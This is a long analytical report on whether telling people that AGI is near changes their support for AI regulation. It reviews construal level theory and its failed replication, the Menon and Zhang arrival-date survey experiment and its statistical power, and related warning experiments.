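# How the belief that AGI is near affects public support for AI regulation

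## The question and how it can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Forecasts of when it will arrive range from the next few years to the second half of the century, and some say it never will. Some heads of technology companies expect human-level AI within the decade, while critics think such forecasts exaggerate what present systems can do. Governments have to decide how much to regulate the companies building these systems, and in democracies public opinion has some influence on that decision.

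Many people who worry about AI assume that if the public understood that AGI might be a few years off, more people would support safety tests, a slowdown or help for workers who lose their jobs. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the only experiment found for this report that varied the arrival date. They regard their results as a challenge to that assumption, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Others expect the message to fail or backfire because people may ignore the forecast, despair, or decide that the forecaster has something to sell.

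### From a date to a vote

The assumption packs several steps into one. For a near date to change policy through public opinion, a person has to pass through five:

1. **Hearing.** The person comes across the forecast and takes in the date.
2. **Belief.** The person accepts the date as roughly right, which may mean giving up an earlier guess.
3. **Concern.** The person worries more about what such a system will do.
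4. **Support.** The person agrees with a particular rule or programme, such as mandatory safety tests.
5. **Weight.** The issue counts when the person votes, gives money or writes to a representative.

A message can have an effect at one step but not at later ones. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) reports that the forecasts in Menon and Zhang's experiment, taken together, raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

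Support may also come from sources other than fear. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) studied attitudes to AI law in the European Union using a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which survey answers depend on which others. People who were interested in AI and looked for information about it knew more about EU regulation, but this engagement did not translate directly into support for legal requirements. One of the strongest predictors of support was whether respondents thought existing EU rules were adequate. Believing that AGI is near could therefore persuade someone that the present rules are too weak without making them more afraid. However, the study found correlations at a single point in time, and it measured awareness of the law, not beliefs about when AGI will arrive.

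The step from supporting regulation to treating it as a priority looks like the hardest. In June 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland) for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, although other polling finds broad support for strong AI regulation. Political scientists call the importance people give an issue its salience. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when salience is low, elites and institutions decide the outcome, and majority support in polls has little influence on whether a rule passes. Their paper is partly a guide to campaigning, and its advice deserves more caution than its polling.

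A message's effect also shrinks at each step from beliefs about when AGI will arrive, to concern, to support for regulation. In an invented example, a message moves beliefs about the date by 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). Each standard deviation of belief moves concern by 0.3, and each standard deviation of concern moves support by 0.3. If the message affects support only in this way, support moves by 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.036 standard deviations. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, that is under two percentage points. An experiment with two groups would need roughly 24,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 2,000 people, the minimum detectable effect (the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find) is about 0.125 standard deviations, more than three times the effect in this example. A null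 result from a survey of ordinary size can therefore rule out a big shift in opinion, but hardly a small one.

### Disbelief, fatalism and backlash

The pessimistic predictions put the break in different places, and a well-designed survey could tell them apart.

Hearing "AGI by 2027" may not change people's support for regulation if they find the forecast absurd. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people systematically underestimate exponential growth, so *AI 2027*, a much-publicised scenario of runaway AI progress, feels unrealistic and is easy to dismiss. They infer this from general research on how people misjudge growth, not from a test of the scenario on readers. If they are right, a survey should find that the near date barely shifts people's own estimates of when AGI will arrive, so their concern and support for regulation do not change.

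Fatalism comes later, between concern and support. The person accepts the date, worries, and concludes that nobody can do anything about it. A near date could itself produce this reaction, since laws take years to write and enforce. Concern would then rise without a rise in support. But this pattern can have other causes, such as support that is already too high to rise much (a ceiling effect) or distrust of the government that would write the rule. To identify fatalism, a researcher has to ask people directly whether regulation could still make a difference, and find that a near date makes them less likely to think so.

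Hype backlash happens when listeners lose trust in the speaker. A chief executive who announces that AGI is close is also advertising a product, and listeners may remember earlier forecasts that failed. Lost trust first makes people doubt the date. They may then turn against regulation too, if they see it as something promoted by a person they think is exaggerating, and support could fall below the level among people who heard no message. The obvious test is to attribute the same message to different speakers.

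All of these reactions may occur at once in different people. If a near date alarms a quarter of the sample and irritates another quarter, average support for regulation may not change, and a researcher who looks only at the average will miss both reactions.

### Construal level theory

The best-known psychological account of how people think about near and distant events is construal level theory, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out in *Temporal Construal* in 2003. They argue that people picture the distant future abstractly, in terms of an event's gist and purpose (high-level construal), and the near future concretely, in terms of detail, context and means (low-level construal). In one of their studies, participants read a list of 19 everyday activities, set either tomorrow or some time next year, and chose between two descriptions of each. For example, "locking a door" could be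 "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". Participants who imagined next year chose more of the descriptions that gave a purpose.

Trope and Liberman argue that distance gives more weight to the value people attach to the abstract picture of an event and less to the value they attach to its details. An event can therefore look better or worse as it approaches, depending on which picture is more pleasant. Communicators often conclude from the theory that a threat must feel near before people will act on it, but it makes no such general prediction. For example, an act seen from far away as cheating should seem worse than the same act seen up close as peeking at a neighbour's exam paper. In another study, participants listed the events they expected on a bad day, either tomorrow or a year from now, and rated how bad each was. The bad day a year away came out worse.

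The theory allows the effect to run in either direction for AI. Someone who thinks of AGI in the abstract as "machines take over", but in concrete terms as a better chatbot at the office, should grow calmer as the expected date gets closer. Someone who thinks of it in the abstract as progress, but in concrete terms as the loss of a particular job, should grow more alarmed. Regulation can also be seen abstractly, as "keeping people safe", or concretely, as fees, delays and inspections, and the abstract version sounds better. Trope and Liberman also report that people give the ease of getting an outcome more weight than its value in near-future choices, and less weight in distant ones. If that holds for laws, a near date would draw attention to whether regulation can work at all, which fatalists doubt.

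The older idea of time discounting, that people give less weight to more distant outcomes, is a clearer reason to expect a near date for AGI to increase support for regulation. But the research that Trope and Liberman review shows that people discount monetary losses less steeply than gains, and large rewards less steeply than small ones. If those laboratory findings carry over to a catastrophe, which is a very large loss, its date should matter comparatively little.

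A large replication has since cast serious doubt on the theory's evidence. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) coordinated 78 laboratories that tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. To test distance in time, they repeated the study of everyday activities with 2,941 participants. The original study found a very large effect of 0.92 standard deviations, but the replication found 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.16. On average, people who imagined next year chose about a third of one extra abstract description out of 19. When the researchers excluded participants who could not correctly recall the time they were asked to imagine, the estimate stayed the same but the interval included zero.

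The manipulation worked, in that participants rated next year as feeling much further away than tomorrow, but they did not think about next year much more abstractly. The effects of distance in space (0.04) and of likelihood (0.03) were indistinguishable from zero. Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, but this disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much nicer the abstract descriptions sounded.

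*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* defends the theory, arguing that the project included many inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing manipulations. It presents a reanalysis of some of the data and a new study, both of which show an effect of time. The complaint about inattention carries limited weight, because removing people who failed the comprehension check left the estimate at 0.08. The complaints about translation and materials are harder to dismiss from the main results, although the effect varied little between laboratories. A separate project had results similar to the replication's. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, describes repeats of 20 published studies with larger samples, and 19 of the repeats failed.

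Calderon and colleagues tested only whether distance changes how abstractly people think, not whether it affects judgement or behaviour. A near date could still change opinion about AI by some other means, but their results remove a good reason to expect it to. Climate communicators have also been advised for years to make the problem feel closer, but *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* finds little evidence that this works on its own.

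### Polls and survey experiments

Pollsters can ask people when they expect AGI and whether they favour a given law, then check whether the answers are correlated. If people who expect AGI soon are more supportive of regulation, that expectation may be the reason. But they may already have been anxious about technology, and the anxiety may have shaped both answers. They may also follow the news more closely or use AI at work. Pollsters can adjust only for the differences they measured.

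To test whether believing AGI is near changes support for regulation, a survey experiment can randomly assign people to read different texts. One group reads that AGI will arrive in 2030, another reads that it will arrive in 2060, and a control group reads no date. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics, anxiety and everything else. If their support for a rule differs by more than chance would explain, the researcher can attribute the difference to the texts.

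An experiment that assigns people to read that AGI will arrive in 2030 or in 2060 measures the effect of reading the text, which can differ from the effect of believing it. Many readers of the 2030 text will not believe it, and some will already expect AGI sooner, so a text meant to alarm them would push their estimate later. A good experiment therefore asks people for their own estimate after they have read the text. The control group also needs care, because its members already have their own expectations from the news and films. Comparing the 2030 and 2060 groups shows the effect of the date. Comparing either group with the control group also captures the effect of everything else in the text, including the reminder that AI exists.

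Most survey experiments measure responses minutes after people read the text. Outside the survey, people hear the forecast many times from people they trust or distrust, along with rebuttals, and may soon forget it. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that their survey could not track changes in the same individuals over time. An ordinary poll cannot do this either. Repeated polls track the public as a whole, but when opinion changes between two of them, other events of those months could explain the change as well as the forecasts could. To learn whether hearing that AGI is near has a lasting effect, researchers would have to assign the message at random and question the same people again weeks or months later, ideally about what they had done as well as what they thought.

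### Date, severity and likelihood

Warnings about AI usually convey several claims at once. "Superintelligence could kill everyone within five years" gives an outcome and a date, and the speaker's confidence suggests a probability. If a warning like that raises support for regulation, the date may have had no effect.

The three can work against one another. In a simple model, concern depends on how bad the outcome would be, multiplied by how likely the person thinks it is, multiplied by a discount for delay. If a person discounts the future at 3% a year, a disaster one year away weighs about 2.7 times as much as the same disaster 35 years away. But if this person gives the near forecast a 10% chance of being right and the distant one a 40% chance, the distant warning worries them more, by about 14 to 10. In this example, the nearer date lowers concern because the loss of credibility outweighs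 the added urgency. With other numbers, the nearer date would raise concern.

Trope and Liberman's later paper, *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), treats time, space, social distance and hypotheticality (how unlikely an event is) as separate dimensions of distance. The word "near" can refer to any of them, which makes them easy to confuse. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. They describe the stronger themes as proximate harms, meaning harms close to daily life. But losing a job also differs from human extinction in severity, familiarity and how plausible it sounds, so the result cannot be used to estimate how a nearer date for AGI would affect support for regulation.

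To separate the effects of timing, likelihood and severity, a study has to vary each one on its own. For example, it can describe the same outcome at the same stated probability with different dates, then keep the date the same and change the outcome. Even then, participants may infer more than they are told. Someone told that AGI will come in 2030 may conclude that it is more certain than if it were due in 2060, or that it will do more damage because society will have had less time to prepare. Researchers therefore also have to ask about perceived likelihood and severity, and check whether the date changed them.

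## The experiment that told people AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. Three groups read a short text, or vignette, about experts who expected "transformative AI" to put people out of work. The predicted outcome was the same for all three, but the date was 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group read no date.

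Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the economy or society on a very large scale. The term is looser than AGI, since a system could radically change the job market without matching people at every task. But Menon and Zhang also describe the forecasts as predictions of human-level AI.

People who read the earlier dates were generally no more worried about job loss and no more in favour of government action, according to the article's abstract, which UC Merced reprinted. This account relies on that abstract and a November 2025 release from UC Merced. Neither gives an effect size, and the release is inconsistent on two of the main results.

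### What people read and what they answered

In every vignette, experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in a wide range of jobs. UC Merced gives software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses as examples. Participants also read about the rapid progress of generative models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The vignettes described unemployment but did not mention that AI might escape human control or kill people, so the experiment concerns one fairly familiar fear about AI.

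Participants then estimated when automation would take their own job and when it would take other people's. They rated how confident they were in those estimates and how much they worried about job loss. They also gave their opinion of several policies, including a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone), limits on automation, funding for job retraining, and more funding for AI research.

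These questions cover belief, concern and support, but not whether anyone would vote differently or write to a representative. Menon and Zhang did ask people for their own forecast after showing them one, which could in principle reveal whether they disbelieved it.

The control group is harder to interpret. Its members got no timeline information, so they may have read either an undated version of the same text or nothing about AI at all. If they read nothing about AI, any difference between them and the dated groups could also reflect the effect of being told that experts expect AI to replace teachers and nurses.

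The questions themselves may also have narrowed the gap between the groups. Everyone, including the control group, had to name a year in which they expected automation to take their job. If they did this before answering the questions on worry and policy, as the order in the release suggests, thinking about losing their job may have alarmed the control group a little too.

### Worry, forecasts and policy support

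The abstract and the release agree about policy and disagree, or are unclear, about much of what should come before it.

| Question | UC Merced, abstract | UC Merced, release |
|---|---|---|
| Did a shorter date raise worry about job loss? | Generally not | "Slightly" in one place; elsewhere, no significant difference from people given distant dates |
| Did people change their own forecasts? | No result given | No meaningful change in one sentence; "somewhat sooner" in another |
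| Did the dated texts, pooled, raise concern about technological unemployment? | Yes | Yes, modestly |
| Did support for the policies change? | No | No |

The abstract is a better source on worry than the press release, because the researchers wrote it to summarise their own tests. Earlier dates did not generally increase concern. The release may have used the phrase "slightly more anxious" because of a small difference that chance could easily have produced.

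The abstract does not settle the conflict over forecasts. The two sentences in the release could both be true if people brought their estimates forward by a year or two and the researchers considered that too little to matter. This would fit their remark that people do not "dramatically revise" their expectations. But what the experiment shows about policy depends heavily on the size of the shift.

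If the vignettes affect support for a policy only by changing when people expect automation, then dividing the change in support by the shift in expectations gives the effect of expectations on support. Suppose the vignettes shifted expectations by 0.5 standard deviations and support did not change, give or take 0.11. A full standard deviation shift in expectations would then change support by at most about 0.22 in either direction, which would be a fairly informative null result. If the vignettes shifted expectations by only 0.1, the same null result would be consistent with an effect of up to about 1.1, which is enormous. The experiment would then show only that reading one short text does not convince people that AI is close, and would provide almost no evidence about people who do come to believe it.

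This distinction may not matter much to a campaigner who plans to publish forecasts, because campaigners can choose their message but not what people believe. It matters more for predicting how the public will react if AI systems themselves, or years of news about them, convince people that AGI is near.

The pooled rise in concern suggests that the texts reminded participants of the threat, whatever year they gave. Fatalism could explain why support did not rise too, but a modest rise in concern should produce only a very small rise in support even among people who are not fatalistic. Neither the abstract nor the release indicates that participants said whether they thought government action could still help.

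### Why the 2060 date raised worry

The strangest result is that, according to UC Merced, only the vignette with the most distant date, 2060, raised worry about job loss by more than chance would usually produce. The question was about job loss within the next decade, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*.

This is hard to explain if people simply accepted the dates they read. In that case, worry about the next ten years should have been highest in the 2026 and 2030 groups, who had good reason to expect transformative AI to take jobs before 2034. The 2060 group had no reason to expect that.

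Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible. Readers who found 2026 absurd might have dismissed the whole text, including more believable parts, such as software doing the work of a legal clerk. With 2060, readers might have found nothing to object to, taken in the list of vulnerable occupations, and concluded that some of those jobs would go well before that date.

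The experiment did not test this explanation, and the release lists the credibility of expert forecasts among the things the design left out. The question about confidence does not test the explanation either, because it concerned people's own predictions. A nurse can be highly confident that no machine will do her job because she thinks the experts are wrong. To test the explanation, the researchers would have had to ask people how believable they found the forecast, or vary its source.

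Alternatively, all three vignettes may have raised worry by about the same amount. If each group had about 610 people and each vignette raised worry by 0.1 standard deviations, each comparison with the control group would have about a 42% chance of being significant. On average, slightly more than one of the three would be significant. Pooling the three groups would raise the chance to about 57%. Finding one significant date out of three and a significant pooled result would therefore be unsurprising even if the date made no difference.

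ScienceBlog claims that the 2060 vignette produced more worry than the 2026 one, but the release does not support that. Even if the 2060 group differed significantly from the control group and the 2026 group did not, that would not show that the 2060 and 2026 groups differed from each other. In an invented example with 610 people per group, the 2060 text raises worry by 0.13 standard deviations, which is significant, and the 2026 text raises it by 0.09, which is not. The difference of 0.04 between them could easily be due to chance.

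The number of tests is another reason for caution. The survey had at least eight outcomes, counting the two job forecasts, confidence, worry and four policies. Comparing each of the three dates with the control group on every outcome makes 24 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would come out significant even if the vignettes had no effect. Neither the abstract nor the release mentions a correction for this. A single result that ran against the researchers' expectations, and that they explained only afterwards, is a good reason to run another experiment but a poor reason to advise anyone to put a later date in their warnings.

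### How small an effect the experiment could find

The smallest effect the survey could have detected depends mostly on the size of each group. If Menon and Zhang divided their sample evenly, each group had about 610 people.

The standard calculation starts with the standard error, the typical amount by which chance alone moves the difference between two groups. Measured in standard deviations of the answers, it is √(1/610 + 1/610), or about 0.057. A measured difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. A true effect of exactly that size would reach significance only half the time, since chance pushes the measured difference down as often as up. For an 80% chance, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.8 × 0.057, or about 0.16 standard deviations.

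Pooling the three dated groups helps a little. Comparing their 1,830 people with the 610 in the control group lowers the standard error to √(1/1,830 + 1/610), or about 0.047, and the minimum detectable effect to 0.13. Even with an unlimited number of people reading vignettes, the minimum detectable effect would only have fallen to about 0.11, because the control group would still have only 610 people.

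| Comparison | People | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) | On an evenly split yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One date against the control group, or against another date | 610 and 610 | 0.16 | 8 percentage points |
| 2026 and 2030 together against 2060 | 1,220 and 610 | 0.14 | 7 points |
| All three dates against the control group | 1,830 and 610 | 0.13 | 6.5 points |

Comparing people told 2026 or 2030 with people told 2060 comes closest to testing whether a near date matters, because everyone in the comparison read a date. It could be expected to detect a shift of about seven points in support for a policy.

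A large shift can therefore be ruled out with some confidence. If reading "2026" had moved support for basic income from 50% to 65%, the experiment would almost certainly have detected it. But it would detect a three-point effect less than one time in five when comparing a single date with the control group, and about one time in four when pooling all three dates. The change of 0.036 standard deviations produced by the chain of small effects in the earlier invented example would reach significance about one time in ten.

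The estimates would narrow the range of possible effects. If the measured difference between two groups was exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.11 to 0.11 standard deviations, which excludes a rise of more than five or six points. If the difference was just short of significance, the interval would reach up to about 0.22, or 11 points. Both would be null results, and "did not impact policy preferences" could describe either.

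These figures assume a simple comparison of averages. Adjusting for characteristics such as age and party would lower the 0.16 to about 0.13 if those characteristics explain 30% of the variation in answers. Correcting for testing three dates would raise it to about 0.19. Neither changes the overall conclusion. Researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group, or some 25,000 in a four-group experiment, to have an 80% chance of finding an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, or two and a half points.

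The null result is still useful, because anyone who claims that a near date transforms public opinion now has to explain why it didn't here. The experiment doesn't rule out that a near date raises or lowers support by a few points.

### Policies for workers and rules for AI companies

Menon and Zhang asked about policies that deal with job loss, most of which have little to do with AI safety. A universal basic income supports people however they lost their income, and retraining prepares them for other work. Funding for AI research could appeal both to people who want to control the technology and to people who want to speed it up, so support for it is weak evidence of attitudes to regulation.

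Limits on automation are the closest item on the list to regulation. They restrict how employers may use machines, whereas most AI safety proposals restrict what developers may build or release, for instance by requiring tests before a new model goes on sale. Neither the abstract nor the release mentions questions about safety tests, developer licences, legal liability or slowing AI development.

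UC Merced nonetheless extends the findings to support for "regulation or safety nets". The experiment tested safety nets but only one form of regulation. The null result for that form is some evidence about support for AI rules generally, but there are reasons to think that support for safety rules might respond differently.

One reason is timing. A government can wait until jobs begin to disappear before it starts a retraining programme and lose only a few years, but a rule that requires companies to test a dangerous system is of little use after the system is released. A nearer date is therefore a stronger argument for safety tests than for retraining. A second reason is that people have long argued about basic income in terms of welfare, taxes and whether people should work. Most Americans with a political opinion probably have settled views on these questions, and a paragraph about AI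 gives them little reason to change their minds. Views about testing AI models are probably less settled, so a message may change them more easily.

There are also reasons to doubt that a near date raises support for regulation. If telling people that AI will arrive soon does not make them more concerned, it is unlikely to make them more supportive of anything that depends on concern. And if a rule is already popular, a message can add little to its support.

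The vignettes would also have been a poor way to study support for safety rules, even with the right questions at the end, because they described machines doing people's jobs well. That may be a reason to want a basic income, but safety testing doesn't help a clerk replaced by software that works as intended. A proper experiment would pair the dates with a danger that the rule is supposed to prevent.

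The findings are also limited because all the participants were American adults who took part in March 2024. It is now 2026, so anyone who repeats the experiment will have to choose new dates, and the participants will have had two and a half more years of experience with AI. According to ScienceBlog, Menon and Zhang suggest questioning the same people several times, or studying reactions to particular AI systems instead of abstract forecasts.

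### Zhang's earlier experiments on automation

Zhang had found much the same thing before ChatGPT existed. As a political scientist at MIT, she ran three survey experiments for the paper "No Rage Against the Machines". Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that economists expected automation to destroy far more American jobs than trade or immigration would, yet many Americans blamed trade and immigration. The experiments tested whether this was because they did not know the facts. If so, telling them about automation should make them less hostile to trade and immigrants, and more interested in programmes that help workers adapt.

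In all three studies, learning about automation did not change people's views on immigration and trade or make them more likely to support retraining. Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019), a notice from the Harvard research centre on technology and society, quotes Zhang's summary that raising awareness of automation did not increase support for policies that prepare workers for disruption.

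In the earlier experiments, the information corrected people's beliefs about how much automation threatened American jobs, but their policy views did not change. Correcting those beliefs was therefore not enough to change policy views. The later experiment is less informative on this point because it is unclear whether people changed their forecasts at all.

Zhang suggested at the time that economic anxiety might not be the main source of support for protectionist politics, and that people might feel threatened by groups they see as outsiders. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggested to Axios that workers might worry about automation and American identity at once. These explanations make sense for immigration and trade but are less convincing for retraining, which involves no obvious outsider. A simpler possibility for retraining is that learning about a threat to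 jobs in general does not make people think a government programme will protect them.

The paper had not been peer reviewed when Axios covered it, but Zhang later published it in the proceedings of a 2022 conference on AI, ethics and society. It gave participants no arrival dates, so it cannot show whether a near date matters. Its findings make it less likely that the null result in the Menon and Zhang study was a fluke of one sample or one set of vignettes. But Zhang worked on both studies and their methods were similar, so the results are not fully independent.

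### Other experiments with time frames

Zhang and Allan Dafoe varied time in another way in an experiment published in a 2019 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They asked 2,000 Americans whether they agreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate, and randomly assigned each person a time frame of 10, 20 or 50 years, or none. The question updated one that the US National Science Foundation had asked eight times between 1983 and 2003 without giving a time frame, according to GovAI's *Trend across time*.

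The time frame people saw made no significant difference to their answers. On a scale where negative numbers mean disagreement, people who saw no time frame averaged −0.52. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, the average was lower by 0.15 for people who saw 10 years, 0.12 for 20 and 0.06 for 50, each with a standard error of 0.08. People were, if anything, slightly more pessimistic about the coming decade than about the coming half-century, but differences at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in five if the time frame had no effect (p = 0.22 for all the groups together). About a quarter of each group answered "don't know".

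The experiment also had too few participants to detect small differences. With a standard error of 0.08, its minimum detectable effect was about 0.22 points on that scale, and the largest difference was 0.15.

Zhang and Dafoe found the result puzzling, because if machines take over more and more work, people should expect more job losses the further ahead they look. They hypothesised that people expect ten turbulent years, after which institutions adapt and the labour market settles down. They thought this was consistent with another finding from the same survey, in which the median respondent gave a 54% chance that high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms the typical person at most economically useful work) would exist within ten years.

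If many of Menon and Zhang's participants already thought this likely, the short dates would not have warned them of anything new. This can only partly explain why the dates had so little effect, because the figure comes from several years before the vignettes and "don't know" may have been the more honest answer for many people.

In the GovAI experiment, changing the number of years in a sentence about AI hardly changed people's answers, even when the question was directly about what would happen in those years. But the researchers asked about jobs, not policy, and did not tell anyone when AI would arrive.

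Larger experiments on AI and work are now appearing. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment, one whose plan the researchers filed in advance, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. To learn why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, they examined what people know about AI and automation and what they believe about the economic effects. Their study was not about how soon AI will arrive, but a sample of that size, split evenly between a near date and a distant one, could detect an effect as small as about 0.05 standard deviations. That is a third of the smallest effect Menon and Zhang could detect with two of their groups.

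One registered study may turn out to be closer to the question. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026) describes a randomised trial by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Harvard Business School and Northwestern on beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning. The entry in the American Economic Association's trial registry omits the design and outcomes so that participants do not discover them. It shows that an online survey assigns each participant at random and that the trial was due to end on 30 September 2026. Whether the trial varies an arrival date is not public. Going by the title, it concerns what people decide to learn in response to their expectations about AI, so it would be evidence about belief and private behaviour, not support for regulation. Research for this report found no later published experiment that varies the arrival date, though one may well exist.

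## Experiments with warnings about AI that gave no date

Many more experiments have warned people about AI without saying when the danger would arrive. They measure how much a warning alone changes concern and support for regulation, but not what a near date does. A date is useful to campaigners only if it adds to the warning's effect.

### Headlines about catastrophe

The largest set of experiments tested critics' claim that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

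One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with the opening lines of its story. Another group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone constant.

Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each kind of harm, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. In the later experiments, participants also rated how likely each harm was within the next ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The table compares people who read the catastrophe headlines with the control group. The adjusted p-values account for the number of tests, since the researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses.

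| Outcome | Experiment and scale | Effect (points) | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
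| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On the ten-point scale, the effect was about half as large relative to the scale's length, and it was not statistically significant after the correction. The effect is probably real, but modest and sensitive to how the question is asked.

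Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction. The drop of 0.42 in May was nearly statistically significant, but it did not replicate in the larger June experiment.

Whatever they had read, participants rated catastrophe as less likely than present harms and thought AI less capable of causing it. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if catastrophe includes extinction. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* presents these results as greater worry about the present than about a possible future. The comparison cannot show that people worried less about catastrophe because it seemed far off, since bias in current AI systems and future extinction differ in much more than timing.

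The question about the next ten years comes closest to measuring perceived imminence. For that question, the article estimates how the catastrophe headlines affected the perceived likelihood of present harms, but not how they affected the perceived likelihood of catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in May they asked about support for AI governance, but the article reports no results for either. The data are in a public archive, so another researcher could check fairly easily whether headlines about extinction changed support for rules.

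### From alarm to support for regulation

An American survey experiment in May 2024 asked 3,165 respondents directly about regulation. Some first read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, others read a matching article on its benefits, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The articles covered everyday subjects like health care, work, public safety and education. The risk article suggested, for example, that students might no longer learn to write.

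Respondents answered on seven-point scales. Compared with the control group, readers of the risk article rated AI's likely effects on daily life 0.80 points more negatively, and their support for developing AI fell by 0.67 points. Their rating of the importance of federal AI regulation rose by only 0.21 points (p = 0.008). Readers of the benefit article rated AI's effects 0.40 points more positively, and their support for regulation did not fall. The published text gives the same pair of figures for support for development and for whether benefits outweigh risks. One pair may be a copying error, so the 0.67 figure is uncertain.

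The p-value and the group sizes, 877 and 1,330, imply that the effect on support for regulation was about 0.12 standard deviations, or about six percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. Menon and Zhang probably had 610 people in each group, and with groups of that size an effect that big would reach significance only about half the time. Their null result on policy is therefore compatible with a date having as large an effect on support for regulation as the 400-word, one-sided warning.

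Even 0.12 may be slightly off, because the survey ended early for anyone in the article groups who spent less than 30 seconds on the text, while the control group had no article to skip. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each group, this rule removed roughly a third of the people assigned an article. Those who remained were probably more patient or more interested in AI than the control group, which may explain part of the measured difference.

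The wording of the policy may also matter. Readers of the risk article moved further (0.31 points) towards agreeing that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. This statement is similar to a call for mandatory safety testing, but it doesn't mention the government. Some people who want more caution may not want it to come from the federal government.

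Shorter warnings seem to have less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested texts and pictures on a nationally representative American sample. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read a one-sentence warning that AI could "spell the end of humanity", and 58% among people who read no message.

An experiment on automation suggests that the type of policy also matters. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a 2022 finding by Gallego and colleagues that information about the risks of new technology increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. Menon and Zhang may have missed an effect because they asked mostly about help for workers, where warnings may be least likely to change opinion.

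### Studies that compared people with their earlier selves

Some larger effects come from studies that asked people the same questions before and after a warning, with no control group. The most careful of these is part of an experiment on a different subject. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", changes people's opinions of it. It made little or no difference. To check that reading could change opinions at all in a single session, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks.

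The 97 people in this group came to view AI's impact on society more negatively and became less confident that testing can make AI safe. Their views on whether users or developers are responsible for harm hardly changed, and neither did their overall expectations about AI replacing human workers. The result on loss of human control, a central subject of such warnings, was inconclusive.

Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times more likely the data are if opinions changed than if they did not. The factor was about 147,000 for societal impact and 37 for safety testing.

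The result for societal impact is more trustworthy than the one for safety testing, because participants answered the same question about societal impact before and after reading. For safety testing, they answered different questions the second time, in a fixed order, and the later questions may have produced more doubtful answers regardless of the reading. Hou and colleagues could have checked this against the other 718 participants, who read neutral explanations of AI and answered the same surveys, but they compared the Doomsday readers' later answers only with their earlier ones.

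If the fall in confidence is real, it could be a problem for campaigners. Someone who reads that AI may be catastrophic and concludes that tests cannot prevent a catastrophe might stop seeing the point of mandatory tests, or might want much stricter rules. The survey did not ask which rules people wanted.

The packet also conveyed urgency. One excerpt said that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons" and called for immediate measures "with the clock ticking", but it gave no year. No group read the same articles without the urgent language, so the experiment cannot show whether the urgency affected the result.

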